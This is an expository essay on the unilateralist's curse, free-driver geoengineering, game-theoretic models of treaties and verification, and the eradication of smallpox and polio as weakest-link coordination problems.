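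This gives some reason to expect a handful of governments considering a plainly dangerous act to be more cautious than thousands of laboratories. People seem to neglect group size most. In the formulas that Baldava fitted to the experimental data, people require about 76% confidence before choosing box B in a group of three and 77% in a group of forty, while the best threshold rises from about 75% to 96%. These figures are approximations made for the simulation, not results that Lewis and colleagues reported. But they suggest that people set about the right threshold in small groups and one that was far too low in large groups.

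### Have lone dissenters usually been right?

The principle of conformity might have prevented a good deal of progress. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that many advances came from mavericks whose contemporaries opposed them, and that following the principle throughout history might not have made the world better. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought a leak would do harm, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

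Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than unsuccessful ones, particularly if the successes were rarer but more spectacular. They add that Ellsberg might have imagined a vote that included outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to see the papers. And even if acting alone has done more good than harm, the curse may have been useful only because it offset excessive deference to authority. They think this deference has weakened in science since the Enlightenment. Scientists now win prizes for originality and for being first, so the curse may be more dangerous than it used to be.

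The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that such deference persists. People still conform by habit and stay loyal to their friends. Institutions still punish dissenters, by withholding funding and promotion if not by imprisonment. Above all, better ways of doing things are hard to find. A general principle of conformity would therefore slow progress further. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. The essay accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but argues that the dangers there are already widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor.

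Schindler and Tubman are weak evidence against the model, which applies only to people who share a concern for the common good and disagree about how to serve it. Their opponents were defending the persecution and slavery that Schindler and Tubman were fighting. One commenter on the essay makes the same point about Ellsberg, since many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. The *Progressive* case shows that people with public-spirited motives do sometimes publish dangerous information about weapons technology.

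The comments also raise a problem with measuring agreement by the number of people who share a view. If 90% of a population takes its view from the same guru, that majority amounts to a single opinion, and the other 10% may hold more independent evidence. Pressure to conform can make this worse, because people who fear disagreeing stop forming their own opinions. The commenter suggests that people should think for themselves but act together, which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues mean by deference.

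Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for testing, even if it might have side effects, because later stages of drug development exist to catch them. A market economy depends on entrepreneurs pursuing ideas that most people think worthless, even though most of these ventures will fail. In the model's terms, the first actor to approve a project in these settings doesn't settle the outcome, because others can still stop it or the damage stays small.

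Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where an extreme disaster has a small chance of happening, where regulation is weak, and where a technology is too new to have been regulated well. His example of an extreme risk is research that gives influenza viruses new abilities. When critics challenged this work, the researchers relied on reviews done internally or by people with similar priorities. Such reviews are standard for ordinary research but were not designed for work that could cause a pandemic. He places future artificial intelligence in all three categories. His argument reduces the number of cases in which acting alone is a serious danger, but most of the technologies that might require near-total compliance are still among them.

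### When one country gains at others' expense

Sharing information would not remove every reason to act alone. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2015) describes a problem that can arise even if no country has made a mistake. His main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere to block about 1% of incoming sunlight. Volcanic eruptions sometimes do this naturally, as in 1991, when Mount Pinatubo's eruption cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5°C over the next year or two.

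Free-riding holds back cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, but solar geoengineering has the opposite problem, because it is cheap enough for one country to launch alone. Weitzman cites a rough estimate of $8 billion a year to offset this century's expected warming, which a determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford. Geoengineering could also deplete the ozone layer, change regional weather and weaken the resolve to cut emissions, and it would not stop the oceans becoming more acidic. A country suffering badly from heat might accept these risks when most others would not.

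Weitzman calls such a country a "free driver". Suppose three countries of equal population want 2, 6 and 10 units of cooling, and cooling costs almost nothing. If the first country supplies its 2 units, the second adds 4 and the third adds another 4. If the third supplies all 10, the others have no reason to add more, and they can't reduce the total unless they can undo the cooling. Either way, the world gets 10 units. In general, the outcome is the highest level that any country wants, and every other country gets more than it would choose.

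How much damage this does depends on whether too much cooling is worse than too little. In Weitzman's model, a country suffers a loss of λ for each unit above its preferred level and 1 − λ for each unit below. He suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, setting λ at ¾, which makes a unit of excess three times as bad as a unit of shortfall. For the three countries above, 10 units of cooling would then produce a total loss of 9, compared with 4.5 for no cooling and 3 for 2 units. If excess and shortfall were equally bad, 10 units would be better than none, though 6 would be better still. A free driver can therefore leave the world better or worse off than if no country had acted. As a remedy, Weitzman proposes an international vote on how much cooling to allow.

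His free driver and the optimistic country imagined by Bostrom and colleagues might release the same particles, but they would respond differently if they accepted all of the other countries' evidence about the effects. The optimist would stop, because it wants what is best for everyone and would see that cooling does more harm than good. The free driver would continue, because it already accepted that others would lose. A real government might be partly both, and its own interests may make it more willing to believe favourable evidence.

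### Geoengineering in the laboratory

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) tested the free-driver prediction with 144 undergraduates at the University of Bologna. The students worked in pairs, with six pairs to a group. In each group, two pairs preferred a group total of 2 units of "production", two preferred 6 and two preferred 10. The instructions never mentioned climate. In each of fifteen rounds, every pair started with 150 points and lost 4 for each unit it produced, plus 10 for each unit by which the group's total differed from the pair's preferred level. The best total for the group as a whole was 6.

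The groups produced an average of 9.8 units, almost exactly the amount sought by the pairs that wanted 10. Those pairs produced 86% of the units. Together, the members of a group earned 82% of what they could have earned at the best level of production.

In half of the sessions, pairs could also spend points to cancel other pairs' production. In the real world, this would be counter-geoengineering, such as releasing particles that absorb sunlight and warm the planet. In theory, this option should reduce the total to 6, but pairs would spend many points in the process, because those that want 10 would produce as much as they can and those that want 2 would cancel as much as they can. Abatayo and colleagues predicted that groups would earn 67% of the maximum, but the groups earned 34%. The table compares average points per round with what each pair would have earned if nobody had produced anything,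 a figure that follows from the payoff rules.

| Level the pair preferred | If nobody produces | Production only | Production and cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 70 | 33 |
| 6 | 90 | 109 | 67 |
| 10 | 50 | 115 | 23 |
| Group's share of the maximum | 75% | 82% | 34% |

Cancelling left every type of pair worse off, including the pairs that wanted less production and so seemed to have the most use for it. The average total was 5.97, very close to the best level of 6, but the total was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds. It was zero or below in about 23% of rounds and 15 or above in about 16%. These misses reduced earnings by 44% of the maximum, compared with 22% for wasted effort.

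Abatayo and colleagues suggest that pairs held back from extreme choices to avoid escalation, which made their choices hard for the others to predict. The misses shrank with experience but never disappeared. They cost just 8% of the maximum in earlier rounds with only two pairs, so having more players seems to have made coordination harder. An option to retaliate may therefore be a poor substitute for an agreement, particularly when many countries have it.

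The experiment left out much that would matter between states. Pairs could not communicate with each other, and production had no side effects beyond the total. Abatayo and colleagues think communication would probably improve the results, and that the threat of military action might restrain a real free driver. Armstrong also finds it hard to believe that a single city would cool the planet over the rest of the world's objections, because powerful countries now negotiate over such matters until all of them accept the result, at least grudgingly. But he relies mainly on countries sharing information and estimates as they negotiate, which would do more to correct an optimist than to stop a free driver. According to Weitzman, experts on international law and politics were largely pessimistic about governing geoengineering.

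### Restraint among researchers

Scientists have sometimes agreed to pause risky research. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists accepted a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The scientists used two of the remedies for the unilateralist's curse by deferring to the group while the question was open and pooling what they knew before deciding.

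Under the moratorium, the scientists would delay their work for several months and could expect to resume it once they had agreed on precautions. That is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a profitable technology or a weapon for good. The case is therefore better evidence that researchers can correct a shared risk of error than that they would hold back when they had a strong and lasting interest in going ahead.

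Researchers have another chance to hold back when they decide whether to publish. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help in making biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused and to seek outside advice on them. The agreement had no legal force. Bostrom and colleagues say only that it may have helped, and a paper rejected by one journal may be accepted by another. Lewis and colleagues cite horsepox, a relative of smallpox, as a case where one team's decision was enough. The team synthesised and published the virus's genome, although other researchers might have refrained because of the biosecurity risks.

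Some techniques let one actor cause trouble at more than one stage. A gene drive makes nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene, instead of the usual half, so the gene can spread through a wild population. It might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but it could also reduce genetic diversity or be used for sabotage. A single laboratory could release such an organism or publish instructions for making one, so an agreement that covered only releases would not prevent publication.

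National laws can bind researchers who would ignore a voluntary agreement. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that if each country sets its own rules, the unilateralist's curse reappears between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the research is the most likely to allow it.

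## When is voluntary restraint enough, and when is a binding institution needed?

Voluntary restraint can work if each actor would hold back once it was sure that the others would. If an actor would go ahead anyway, reassurance does not help, and restraint requires changing what the actor gains or loses by going ahead. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for each situation.

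### Assurance and temptation

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, holding back is a country's best choice if everyone else does the same and its worst if they do not. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part, although each could catch rabbits alone. The table adapts the payoffs from a simple version in Crawford (1991), *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*.

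| One country's choice | Its payoff if the other holds back | Its payoff if the other goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 2 | 0 |
| Go ahead | 1 | 1 |

The country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too. Two countries that trust each other can keep holding back without any penalties, while two that don't will both go ahead. Verification, a way to check on each other, may then be all they need. The atomic bomb builders Bostrom imagined were in this position if they would have waited once they were sure Germany was waiting too.

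In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two countries does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. Suppose that when one country holds back, it loses 5, but both countries gain 3 from its restraint.

| One country's choice | Its payoff if the other holds back | Its payoff if the other goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | −2 |
| Go ahead | 3 | 0 |

Each country gets 2 more by going ahead, whatever the other does, so both go ahead and get 0, although each would get 1 if both held back. Perfect verification would not help, because a country that knew the other was holding back would still do better by going ahead. A penalty of more than 2 for going ahead would solve the problem, as would a reward of more than 2 for holding back. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 4.

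In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett warns against treating coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas alike. In a coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, countries can reach the best outcome without a central authority. They may not be able to do so in a prisoner's dilemma, because no third party can effectively enforce agreements between states.

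Whether voluntary restraint is enough depends partly on what governments believe about a technology. A government that expects a project to end in disaster for everyone, itself included, needs only assurance that others will hold back too. One that expects to control the project and profit from it is tempted to proceed even if others hold back. Rivals may disagree about which outcome to expect, and a treaty that only offers reassurance would then restrain one of them and not the other.

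### Assurance in large groups

Even when no one would gain by defecting while others cooperate, people may not trust a large group enough to risk cooperating themselves. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested this with a weakest-link game in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. According to Crawford's account, undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. Each student therefore earned $1.30 per round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

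No student could gain by choosing a lower effort than the rest of the group. Large groups still fell to the lowest effort, while most students in fixed pairs reached the highest.

| Version of the game | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 to 16 people | 72% fell to the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| The same people, with effort made free | 96% chose the highest effort by the fifth round |
| The same people, with the cost restored | 84% fell to the lowest effort within five rounds |
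| Pairs that stayed together | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Pairs that changed every round | No clear trend |

Nearly all the students chose the highest effort in the second version, where it carried no risk, which suggests that they understood the game. Coordination was difficult because small doubts about each person add up. Suppose a student thinks that each of the others is 95% likely to choose 7 and will otherwise choose 1. With one partner, choosing 7 earns $1.24 on average. With fifteen others, the chance that all of them choose 7 is only 46%, so choosing 7 earns about $0.66 on average, less than the $0.70 guaranteed by choosing 1. Di Girolamo (2015) also found that groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six.

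The payment rule also mattered. In a related experiment, van Huyck and colleagues based pay on the group's median effort instead of its lowest, so one cautious person could no longer drag down everyone's pay. The groups, usually of nine people, nearly always settled at their starting median within ten rounds. If a danger depends on every actor, a large agreement therefore needs much stronger reassurance than a small one, even if all its members want it to succeed.

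Differences between countries also complicate treaties on weakest-link goods, which *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) examines. Side payments can bring in a reluctant country, but countries can then free-ride again by leaving others to make the payments.

Suppose two countries value a complete ban at 4 each, a third values it at 1, and observing the ban costs each country 2. The third country will refuse unless it receives at least 1. Either of the other two could pay that and still come out ahead, so each would rather the other paid. Barrett suggests that payments to poorer countries had a similar effect in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer. The hardest task became getting rich countries to pay, rather than getting them to cut their own emissions.

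### How many countries would join a treaty?

Countries tempted to go ahead might still agree on a treaty that makes restraint worthwhile, but no one can force them to join. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1997) calculates how many would join a self-enforcing treaty, which is one that no party gains by leaving or breaking.

In the simplest version of his model, each of N identical countries either holds back or does not. Holding back takes c from a country's own payoff and adds b to every country's payoff, including its own. If z countries hold back, each of them gets bz − c and each of the others gets bz. With 100 countries, c = 1 and b = 0.3, each country gets 29 if all of them hold back. But if one country stops while the others continue to hold back, it gains 1 and loses only 0.3.

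Barrett assumes that treaty members decide together whether to hold back, and that they hold back only if it benefits them as a group. If k members hold back, each gets 0.3k − 1, which is positive only if k is at least four.

| Countries in the treaty | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (they do not hold back) | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 14 | 15 |
| 100 | 29 | no outsiders |

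In this 100-country example, a four-member treaty is stable because if one member left, the other three would stop holding back and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.2 to 0. A five-member treaty is unstable because a member could raise its payoff from 0.5 to 1.2 by leaving while the other four continued to hold back. Every country would gain if all 100 joined, but each does better by staying out of any treaty that can survive without it. The total payoff across all countries is 116 with the four-member treaty, compared with 2,900 under full membership.

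The number of members is the smallest whole number above c/b. If the benefit rises to 0.5, full membership would be worth 49 to each country, but only three would join. If the benefit is 0.0101, all 100 join, but each gains only 0.01. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can secure full cooperation among the world's countries only when they have little to gain from it. This conclusion applies where a country loses by holding back alone. A country whose own benefit from restraint exceeds the cost will hold back without a treaty.

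Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a violator by suspending their own restraint, but Barrett shows why this threat weakens as the group grows. Suppose a country cheats once and then resumes restraint, while the others suspend theirs for one period to punish it. In a group of four, each of the other three gets 0.3 by punishing and would get 0.2 if they all forgave immediately, so they have reason to carry out the punishment. In a group of 100, each still gets 0.3 by punishing but would get 29 if they all forgave, so they would rather forgive, and a country considering cheating knows this. Four is again the largest group that can maintain full restraint.

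In this model, deciding whether to join becomes a game of chicken, in which each player wants someone to act but would prefer it to be somebody else. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) gives a two-country example in which acting costs 2 and the benefit to each country is 3 if one acts and 4 if both do. A country that acts alone nets 1 while its neighbour gets 3. If both act, each nets 2, and if neither acts, both get 0. Proof that its neighbour is acting therefore gives a country a reason to do nothing, whereas in an assurance game it would be a reason to act.

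### Is a legal duty enough?

Most states keep most of their treaty commitments, but scholars disagree about why. According to Barrett, the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argue that states comply because of a strong norm of keeping agreements. Treaties seldom authorise sanctions, and members seldom use those that exist. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply that states comply easily because they promise little that they would not have done anyway.

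The Helsinki Protocol of 1985, which required a 30% cut in sulphur emissions from 1980 levels, fits the second view. Arce and Sandler report that most signatories had already met the target, or were well on their way, when they adopted it. On average, they had made two-thirds of the required cut before the treaty was drafted.

To test how much the norm could achieve, Barrett assumes that every country always keeps its word. In the example with 100 countries, the treaty still attracts only four members, because no norm obliges a state to join. He also finds that a treaty that can deter its members from leaving needs no separate threat to make them comply. At worst, a cheating member behaves as if it had left, so the same threat deters both cheating and leaving.

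But this version of the model assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. A country that cheats on a treaty in secret may avoid the response that others have threatened if it leaves openly. If violations are easy to hide, a treaty may need inspectors to check compliance even if it has no trouble attracting members.

A legal duty can still discourage states from breaking their promises. In his article on the international commons, Barrett notes that a violator's damaged reputation may make it harder for it to enter future agreements, and that even one violation could weaken respect for treaties generally. These consequences are less of a deterrent to a state that believes a new weapon or technology would free it from needing other agreements later.

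### Turning temptation into coordination

A treaty can sometimes change the payoffs so that countries want to join if enough others do. One way is to restrict trade with countries that stay outside, as the Montreal Protocol did. In the example with 100 countries, staying out saves a country 0.7. If each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 0.02, a treaty with ten members costs each outsider only 0.2, so countries still gain by staying out. With more than 35 members, the lost trade exceeds 0.7 and every outsider wants to join. Countries then face a coordination problem, in which the treaty grows to include everyone only if it first gets more than 35 members.

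Trade restrictions usually hurt both sides. If a member also loses 0.02 for each restriction it imposes, the turning point rises from 35 members to 67, because an early member must restrict trade with most of the world. Once 99 countries have joined, the threat is easy to believe, because each member gives up only 0.02 in trade to put pressure on a country whose restraint is worth 0.3 to it.

Sanctions can restrict travel rather than trade. In *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) combined a treaty model with a model of how infections spread between countries. When identical countries could not deter free-riders, a stable agreement had only three members. They then allowed members to restrict travel to and from countries outside the agreement, at a cost to both sides. They conclude that coalitions can achieve much higher vaccination coverage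 at lower cost if they can deter free-riding.

Another option is a minimum participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only after a set number of countries have ratified it. If the treaty among 100 countries required all of them, each would ratify if it believed its choice was between a payoff of 29 and nothing. But if one refused, the other 99 would each get 28.7 by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to rewrite the clause. A threshold of four is credible because if one of the four dropped out, the other three would gain nothing by continuing, which is also why the four-member treaty is stable. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require, and suggests that these clauses usually serve to coordinate countries rather than to deter free-riders.

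Technical standards can also make joining a treaty attractive when adopting them becomes more worthwhile as more countries do so. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, give the example of MARPOL, a treaty that set technology standards to limit the oil that tankers release into the sea. This approach will not work for every technology, since a safety measure that only slows its user down becomes no more attractive when others adopt it.

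### When fear of disaster enforces the agreement

Danger itself can also hold an agreement together, as in Barrett's six-player game with a known threshold, where nature in effect enforced the treaty.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and each chip contributed paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If a group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding, and then decided how many chips to contribute. Some groups didn't know the exact size of the loss, some didn't know the exact number of chips needed, and some knew neither.

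| What was uncertain | Average number of chips contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss (€10 to €20) | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

When students knew the threshold, 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, one person gave far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, at least three-quarters of students gave less than they had pledged. With only the threshold uncertain, students pledged an average of 158 chips per group, or 15.8 each, but gave 77 per group.

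The payoffs explain the difference. If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else gives 15 chips, a student who also gives 15 ends with €32.50, while one who gives nothing ends with €22.75. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. Each of these chips costs the student who gives it €1 and is worth €0.20 to that student, counting the smaller expected loss and the €0.05 payment. It is worth €2 to the group, so the students again face a prisoner's dilemma.

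Reducing the uncertainty helps only if little of it remains. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty was below a certain level and fail when it was above it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report the results in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. No group avoided disaster when the threshold could be anywhere between 140 and 160, but 40% did when it could be anywhere between 145 and 155.

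Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a late warning could avert disaster in groups that had started out uncertain about the threshold. Their 240 participants played in groups of six over ten rounds, contributing up to $4 each per round from an initial $40. A group that fell short of the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some uncertain groups learned that the range had narrowed. A range of $108 to $132 increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, though not reliably. A range of $84 to $156 did not have this effect.

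These experiments used small sums of money, and avoiding disaster cost much less than suffering it. They still give reason to doubt that a shared fear of catastrophe will be enough when nobody knows how far a technology can advance safely. If everyone instead accepts that a particular act, such as releasing a certain pathogen, would be disastrous, then the threshold is that act, and restraint depends on whether any capable actor would want to commit it.

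### When binding institutions are most useful

The case for a binding institution is strongest when countries are strongly tempted to go ahead. In the two-country prisoner's dilemma above, a country gains 2 by going ahead, and a small loss of reputation might not outweigh that. Members may need to agree in advance on larger penalties, or on rewards for compliance, and the institution must be able to deliver them. A binding treaty without credible penalties has the same weakness as a voluntary pledge, apart from whatever importance states attach to the legal duty.

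Hidden violations further strengthen the case for a binding institution. Suppose the same two countries plan to hold back for twelve years, each receiving a benefit of 1 a year. A secret violator gets 3 a year until it is caught, after which the agreement collapses and it gets 0. If the other country finds out after one year, the violator has gained 2 and will lose 11. If detection takes four years, the violator gains 8 and loses 8, so the prospect of collapse no longer deters it. Faster detection can therefore reduce the need for penalties.

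Retaliation is less useful if the harm is irreversible, because it cannot restore what the victims have lost. It may also fail to deter a violator, which could gain a lasting military advantage or cause so much damage that nobody is left to respond. An agreement on such a technology has to stop preparations, for example by controlling materials, facilities or tests. That usually requires detailed rules and regular inspections, which are hard to arrange informally.

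The time available to respond also matters. If inspectors can detect a forbidden project six months before it is finished, but governments need a year to agree on a response, the warning comes too late. Governments can shorten the delay by deciding beforehand what evidence will trigger which response. Where a violation takes years to become dangerous, they have time to negotiate after discovering it, and a looser agreement may be enough.

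### Softer means

Hard law means precise legal duties, often backed by a body that interprets or enforces them, while soft law means looser or non-binding commitments. Soft law is usually quicker to negotiate and easier to revise when the facts change. It can also attract states that would refuse stricter terms.

Suppose ten countries each create an equal, small risk. A strict treaty that removes 90% of each member's risk but attracts six countries cuts the total by 54%. A soft pledge that removes 40% but attracts all ten cuts it by 40%. If the strict treaty attracts only four, it cuts the total by 36%, so the pledge is better. This comparison assumes the risks add up. If any single holdout can cause the whole disaster and is very likely to do so, neither agreement offers much protection.

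Norms work best when states can see what others do and value each other's good opinion. They may be enough to sustain restraint in an assurance game, because each state already wants to hold back if the rest do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a norm works only if breaking it brings enough shame, or puts enough future cooperation at risk, to outweigh the gain from going ahead.

States can also start with a small club instead of a universal agreement. Van Huyck's pairs show one advantage, since two parties that deal with each other repeatedly can build confidence more easily than sixteen. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) says that most experts see small agreements and universal negotiations as compatible. It cites the common view that the United States and China made their joint climate announcement to encourage less motivated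 countries. A club could solve a problem on its own if its members were the only actors able to do the dangerous thing. Otherwise, it needs a way to attract or restrain the other capable actors.

Export controls can restrain a country that has agreed to nothing. By denying it equipment or materials, suppliers can prevent or delay its development of a technology. But if four of the five countries that make an essential component refuse to sell it, the buyer can go to the fifth, which may charge more because its competitors have withdrawn. The suppliers may therefore need a binding agreement among themselves. Controls also lose their effect if the buyer learns to make the component itself, so they are most promising when there are few suppliers and substitutes are hard to develop.

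### When inspection is a threat

Inspection can make an agreement enforceable but can also endanger the country that admits the inspectors. To confirm that a country has no forbidden weapons, inspectors may need to visit the sites where it keeps its permitted ones, and what they learn could help an enemy plan an attack. At a civilian laboratory, they might learn trade secrets or how to copy its methods. A government may therefore refuse inspections even if it has nothing illegal to hide.

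The figures from the prisoner's dilemma show how this can prevent an agreement. Mutual restraint is worth 1 to each country, and cheating gains 2. If the penalty for a violation is 3, inspectors must catch more than two-thirds of violations to deter cheating. Suppose inspections this thorough would reveal enough to reduce each country's security by 1.5. Both would refuse, because that loss is larger than the benefit of mutual restraint. Lighter inspections might reduce security by only 0.4 but catch just 40% of violations, so the penalty would have to exceed 5. If nobody can impose a penalty that large, the countries cannot reach an enforceable agreement, although both would be better off if they held back.

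Giving inspectors more access does not always make an agreement easier to reach. Countries need a form of inspection that reveals violations without revealing much else. For example, a monitor at the exit of a plant might detect forbidden material without showing how the plant works. Alternatively, an international inspectorate could examine sensitive information and tell other governments only whether it had found a violation. This would help only if the inspected country trusted the inspectors to keep its secrets and its rivals trusted the inspectors' findings. The problem is hardest where permitted and forbidden work use the same equipment, because inspectors must look closely at the permitted work to tell the two apart.

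## How did smallpox eradication and the ozone treaty bring in nearly every country?

Smallpox eradication and the Montreal Protocol both reached nearly every country, but for different reasons. Most governments wanted to be rid of smallpox, and some needed help to do it. Many countries could gain by continuing to use ozone-depleting chemicals while others stopped, so the treaty had to make staying out unattractive.

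### Finishing smallpox

A disease dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If a case would infect five people in an unprotected population, a country must protect more than 80% of its people. At 85%, each case infects 0.75 others on average and outbreaks shrink, but at 70% each infects 1.5 and they grow. Suppose nine countries of equal size reach 95% and a tenth reaches 70%. The average is 92.5%, but the disease survives in the tenth country and can return to any of the others if their protection lapses. Eradication therefore follows the weakest-link rule, with a threshold that every country must exceed.

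The last infected countries therefore mattered to every other country. By 1973 only five remained, according to the Center for Global Development, an American research institute.

Agreeing to eradicate smallpox was easier than doing it. The Soviet Union proposed eradication in 1958 to the World Health Assembly, where World Health Organization (WHO) member states make decisions, and the Assembly approved it unanimously the next year. The resolution brought little money. Over the next seven years, some thirty countries in Africa, Asia and South America stopped transmission, but smallpox persisted in Brazil, Indonesia, the Indian subcontinent and most of sub-Saharan Africa. WHO began an intensified campaign in 1967.

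The nature of smallpox made the campaign feasible. *The cost of disease eradication* (1999) notes that smallpox caused acute illness, had no animal reservoir and did not persist in healthy carriers, and that an effective vaccine existed. Health workers could therefore find nearly every chain of infection by looking for people with the rash. They isolated each patient, traced and vaccinated the patient's contacts, and vaccinated those people's contacts too. This "ring" of immune people stopped the virus from spreading further. The method worked partly because smallpox patients seldom infected others before they were visibly ill, and because vaccination could still protect someone within a few days of exposure.

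Ring vaccination was also easier for weak governments to carry out. In a country of 50 million people, protecting 80% means vaccinating 40 million. If the country has 100 outbreaks and each ring contains 500 people, 50,000 vaccinations may be enough. But health workers must find every outbreak, because a missed one can restart the spread.

The last naturally occurring case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. The World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, after two more years of searching for cases.

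### Who paid for smallpox eradication?

The smallpox campaign cost about $23 million a year between 1967 and 1979. International donors provided $98 million in total and the infected countries $200 million, so the poorer countries paid about two-thirds. The United States now saves its entire contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate against the disease or treat it.

The smallpox campaign struggled for funds, even though Barrett's *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) puts the global benefits of eradication at more than 400 times the costs. In theory, neither the infected countries nor the donors should have had much reason to free-ride. WHO's 1967 resolution set aside $2.4 million a year from members' compulsory contributions, only about a tenth of what the campaign went on to cost. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* summarises Barrett's explanation that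 each rich country could expect another to pay, and that no strong lobby was pressing governments to fund eradication.

Smallpox is therefore good evidence that a weakest-link problem can be solved without penalties for refusing to take part, but weaker evidence that shared interest is enough. Even with a benefit-cost ratio of 400 to 1, somebody had to persuade donors to pay for work in other countries, and Barrett concludes success was not inevitable.

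### Why polio persists

Eradicating polio is also a weakest-link problem, and governments have been trying to do it since 1988. By 2025 the effort had cost $22 billion, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Smallpox eradication cost about $300 million, and inflation accounts for only a small part of the difference.

Of the three types of wild poliovirus, only type 1 survives, and it remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The table's figures for confirmed cases up to 2025 come from WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026). The latest figures come from WHO's regional bulletin, as reported in ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026), and from Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026).

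| Year | Afghanistan | Pakistan | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21 | 12 | 0 |
| 2019 | 29 | 147 | 0 |
| 2020 | 56 | 84 | 0 |
| 2021 | 4 | 1 | 1 (Malawi) |
| 2022 | 2 | 20 | 8 (Mozambique) |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024 | 25 | 74 | 0 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 | 0 |
| 2026 | 42 (to 25 October) | 12 (to 4 December) | 0 (to 11 August) |

Afghanistan's total may already be higher. The Tribune's *Pakistan reports ninth polio case from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) puts it at 50 cases by early November, but that figure comes from Pakistani reports rather than WHO.

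These counts include only a small share of infections. Roughly one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the 52 cases in 2025 suggest about ten thousand infections. Health workers cannot vaccinate the contacts of people they have no reason to suspect are infected, so they must vaccinate nearly all young children repeatedly and test sewage for the virus. In 2025 WHO recorded 760 positive environmental samples, including three from Germany, which had no cases.

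Low case counts can also mislead. In 2021 the two endemic countries had only five cases between them, and eradication looked close. But the programme missed its goal of stopping transmission by the end of 2023, and a resurgence followed in 2024, according to the *24th IMB Report* (2025) from the Independent Monitoring Board, which reviews the programme. The board thought Pakistan's apparent progress between 2021 and 2023 was probably a by-product of measures against Covid-19.

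In February 2026, WHO's member states reaffirmed their commitment to eradicating polio, according to *Vaccines are bringing us closer to the eradication of polio* (2026) by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign. The failure therefore does not come from a refusal to sign up. Since 2014 WHO has also classed the spread of polio as an international health emergency, which allows its director-general to issue recommendations to affected countries. Further commitments or recommendations would do little for children whom vaccinators cannot reach.

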